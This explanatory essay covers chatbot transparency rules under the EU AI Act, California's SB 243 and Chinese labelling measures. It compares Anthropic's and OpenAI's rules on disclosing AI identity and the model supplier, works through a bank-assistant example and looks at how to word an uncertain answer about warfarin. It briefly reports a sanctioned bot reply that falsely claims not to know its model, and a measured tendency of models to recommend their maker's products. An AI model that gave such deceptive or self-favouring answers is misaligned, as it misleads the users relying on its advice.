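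Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Companies that break this rule risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, but those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to do so.

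The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that one purpose of the chatbot rule is to help people calibrate their trust. One prominent notice before the first exchange that the assistant is an AI is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings such as health and financial advice. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own, and neither is the word "assistant" or the statement "this system uses LLMs". The assistant must also identify itself as an AI when someone asks.

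California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators of chatbots that can serve as companions to disclose that the bot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Users known to be minors get a reminder at least every three hours by default. The law excludes bots that businesses use only for customer service.

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file data. The hidden labels must include the name or code of the company offering the service. Since April 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China has also told companies to show the name and registration number of the model behind an app, either prominently or on the app's product details page.

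| Rules | Being an AI | Whose model it is | Persona | Reliability of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Never deny it to a sincere questioner | May withhold, may not deny | Businesses may choose it | Convey confidence accurately |
| OpenAI (October 2025) | Don't mislead, unless told to | May deflect if told to | Businesses may choose it | Express doubt that matters to the user |
| EU, Article 50 | Tell users unless obvious | No duty | Must not hide that it is an AI | No duty |
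| California, SB 243 | Tell users who could be misled | No duty | Must not hide that it is an AI | No duty |
| China | Label the content | Name the registered model | No duty in the labelling measures | No duty |

The laws mostly require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, which most users already know. None requires an assistant to say how likely a given answer is to be right. This makes some sense, because an inspector could hardly check millions of individual estimates, but a regulator could require companies to publish error rates by subject. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to state how accurate those systems are, though only in instructions for the organisations that use them. The EU has postponed these requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

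The Commission says that AI agents, which act for people by making bookings or sending messages, should disclose whom they are acting for as well as that they are AI. For someone deciding how far to trust advice, whom the assistant works for may matter more than who trained the model.

### A bank's assistant on another company's model

Suppose a bank offers an assistant called Ava that runs on another company's model. A customer asks whether she can take money out of a fixed-term savings account early, and Ava wrongly tells her there is no penalty. The customer believes it because she trusts the bank.

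The mistake could have come from either company. The bank may have given Ava last year's terms, or the model may have misread the right ones. The customer can't tell which, so the bank should take responsibility for both. The bank is also responsible for disclosure under EU law. Because it had Ava developed and offers it under its own name, it counts as Ava's provider and must make sure customers know Ava is an AI.

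Ava may withhold its supplier's name and the wording of its instructions, because the customer can judge an answer about her savings account without them. Supermarkets likewise sell own-brand cereal without naming the manufacturer, and shoppers hold the supermarket responsible. But Ava should not claim to be human or deny that it runs on a particular model when it does.

The two companies' rules differ when the customer asks which model the assistant runs on. OpenAI gives the example of a bot called Fred, built on GPT-4, whose owner has told it to say that it doesn't know or to deflect. The approved reply begins "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred", which is untrue because Fred's instructions name GPT-4. OpenAI adds that using a model's output to mislead people may break its usage policies. In the same section, it ranks refusing to answer above lying, so a plain refusal would fit that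 ranking better. Under Anthropic's rules, Ava could refuse to answer but could not pretend not to know.

If Ava said "no" when a customer named the wrong model but declined to answer when they named the right one, the customer could identify the supplier by going down a list. Ava would therefore have to give the same reply every time, such as "I'm Ava, the bank's AI assistant. I can't say which company's model I run on, but the bank is responsible for what I tell you." The last clause is honest only if the bank actually accepts that responsibility.

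OpenAI defends the freedom it gives businesses partly by noting that anyone who wants a transparent experience can use OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT. That doesn't help this customer much, because ChatGPT can't see the bank's records of her account.

The supplier's name becomes important if the customer asks whether to buy shares in the company that made the model. Ava has a conflict of interest that the customer can't see, and OpenAI's own definition of lying includes withholding a fact that would materially change the customer's understanding. Ava should either disclose the connection or decline to give an opinion on the shares.

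Anonymity also weakens the supplier's incentive to be careful. If customers don't know who made the model, they can't punish the maker for its mistakes, and only the bank can complain or change supplier. The bank may be better at this than its customers if it reviews thousands of conversations, because it can then spot errors that no single customer would recognise.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024), a book-length report led by Google DeepMind, distinguishes trust in an assistant from trust in its developer. A user can ask whether each is competent and whether its aims fit her interests. Ava has two companies behind it, so she can ask six questions, two about Ava and two about each company.

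| | Competence | Aims |
|---|---|---|
| Ava | Does it get questions about accounts right? | Does it steer customers towards dearer products? |
| The bank | Did it supply current terms and test Ava on them? | What does it earn if the customer follows the advice? |
| The model's maker | How often does its model misread a document? | What may it do with the conversation? |

The bank's reputation is evidence about the middle row. It is weak evidence about the top row if the bank has never run a chatbot before, and almost no evidence about the bottom row. A customer who trusts Ava because her branch has treated her well for 20 years is relying on her experience of a service that Ava may not resemble.

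### Citing the maker's reputation

Suppose the assistant tells the patient, "My maker is known for its careful safety work, so you can rely on this." That remark is a poor reason to believe this answer, though the claim about the maker may be true and a maker's record is legitimate evidence when a reader can't check the answer herself.

If the maker's name is on the screen, a user asking about a dose has probably already taken it into account, and an assistant that praises its maker may lead her to count it twice. The praise also can't help her tell whether the answer is right, because an assistant trained to give it would do so equally often in right and wrong answers. The odd-looking dose in the example of providers A and B was informative because it was more common in wrong answers. The praise would also offer reassurance when she might otherwise have called a pharmacist.

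A careful company could object that this rule hides its real advantage over careless ones. But it can still advertise its record under its own name, where readers will recognise advertising, and outside testers can confirm or dispute it. The assistant can also discuss the record when asked, and an honest one would give a figure for the kind of question at hand and say who measured it, for example "In my maker's own tests, this model got 6% of drug-interaction questions wrong. I don't know of an independent test." The assistant should be just as ready to give a figure that makes its maker look bad.

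### Recommending a rival's product

OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for the company as a goal, and businesses can't override that rule. In OpenAI's example, a user on the free plan who is short of money wants coding hints and help with emails, and the assistant should tell them that the free plan may be enough. The assistant should also write a critique of OpenAI when asked. Anthropic's constitution likewise gives the company's interests no special weight in Claude's advice.

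Such rules may not be enough, because a preference can get into a model without anyone intending it. Parikh found that Anthropic's models recommended Claude far more often than other companies' models did. Companies could test for such a preference by showing a model the same product descriptions with the names swapped. If the model keeps choosing its maker's name regardless of which description goes with it, the model is responding to the name.

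In the conversation, the assistant should mention its connection to its maker, ask what the user needs and give reasons she can check, such as the price or the privacy terms. It should recommend a rival's product when that fits her needs better, but always recommending rivals to look fair would also mislead people.

An assistant that discloses its connection to its maker should still give fair advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some of the advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A model has no conscience that disclosure could ease, but the company that trains it might feel freer to favour its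 own products once the connection is disclosed.

A shop's or a bank's assistant is different, since customers expect it to sell its owner's products. OpenAI lets a shop tell its assistant not to bring up competitors, and OpenAI's example instruction also rules out disparaging them. The assistant still should not present a sales pitch as a comparison. If a customer asks Ava whether the bank's savings rate is the best available, Ava can say that it only has information about the bank's own accounts and that a comparison site will show the others.

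### When there are too many warnings

All these disclosures together could make an answer hard to find. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", where people stop noticing a message they see all the time. OpenAI's March 2026 release notes list fewer unnecessary caveats as an improvement in GPT-5.3 Instant.

A warning that people notice can also make them reject good answers. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 950 are right. If a general warning makes users reject 10% of them at random, they lose 95 right answers to avoid 5 wrong ones. If the assistant instead flags 100 answers, including 30 of the 50 wrong ones, and users check only those, they recheck 70 right answers and have a chance to catch 30 mistakes.

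This is a good argument against repeating the same notice under every answer, but a weak one against disclosure. The assistant can say once that it is an AI, and again if someone seems confused. The names of the model and its maker can go on a page that users can find, along with the maker's error rates. A persona's aims should be disclosed when they affect the advice. The assistant should express doubt next to the claim it concerns, and only when that doubt should change what the user does.

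### Wordings for one uncertain answer

The warfarin patient now knows that she shouldn't take ibuprofen, and asks whether she can take paracetamol every day for two weeks instead. Paracetamol is usually the safer painkiller for people on warfarin, but taking it regularly can strengthen warfarin's effect by an amount that varies from person to person. Nobody seems to have tested the wordings below against each other.

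| Wording | What it gives her to check |
|---|---|
| "Yes, paracetamol is safe with warfarin." | Nothing, and it hides the doubt |
| "I'm an AI and can make mistakes. Please consult a professional." | Nothing specific, and it would fit any answer |
| "I'm 80% confident that this is safe." | Nothing, because it doesn't say where the doubt lies |
| "Paracetamol is usually safer than ibuprofen with warfarin. I'm not sure about two weeks of daily use, because that can make warfarin act more strongly." | The particular claim that is in doubt |
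| "Paracetamol is usually safer than ibuprofen with warfarin. I'm not sure about two weeks of daily use, because that can make warfarin act more strongly and raise your risk of bleeding. Before you start, ask your pharmacist or warfarin clinic, 'Do I need an extra INR test if I take this every day?' INR is the blood test that shows how strongly your warfarin is working." | The doubtful claim, whom to ask, what to ask them and the test that would settle it |

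On a small screen, the assistant could shorten the last version to "Probably fine for a day or two, but I'm not sure about two weeks. Ask your pharmacist whether you need an extra INR test."
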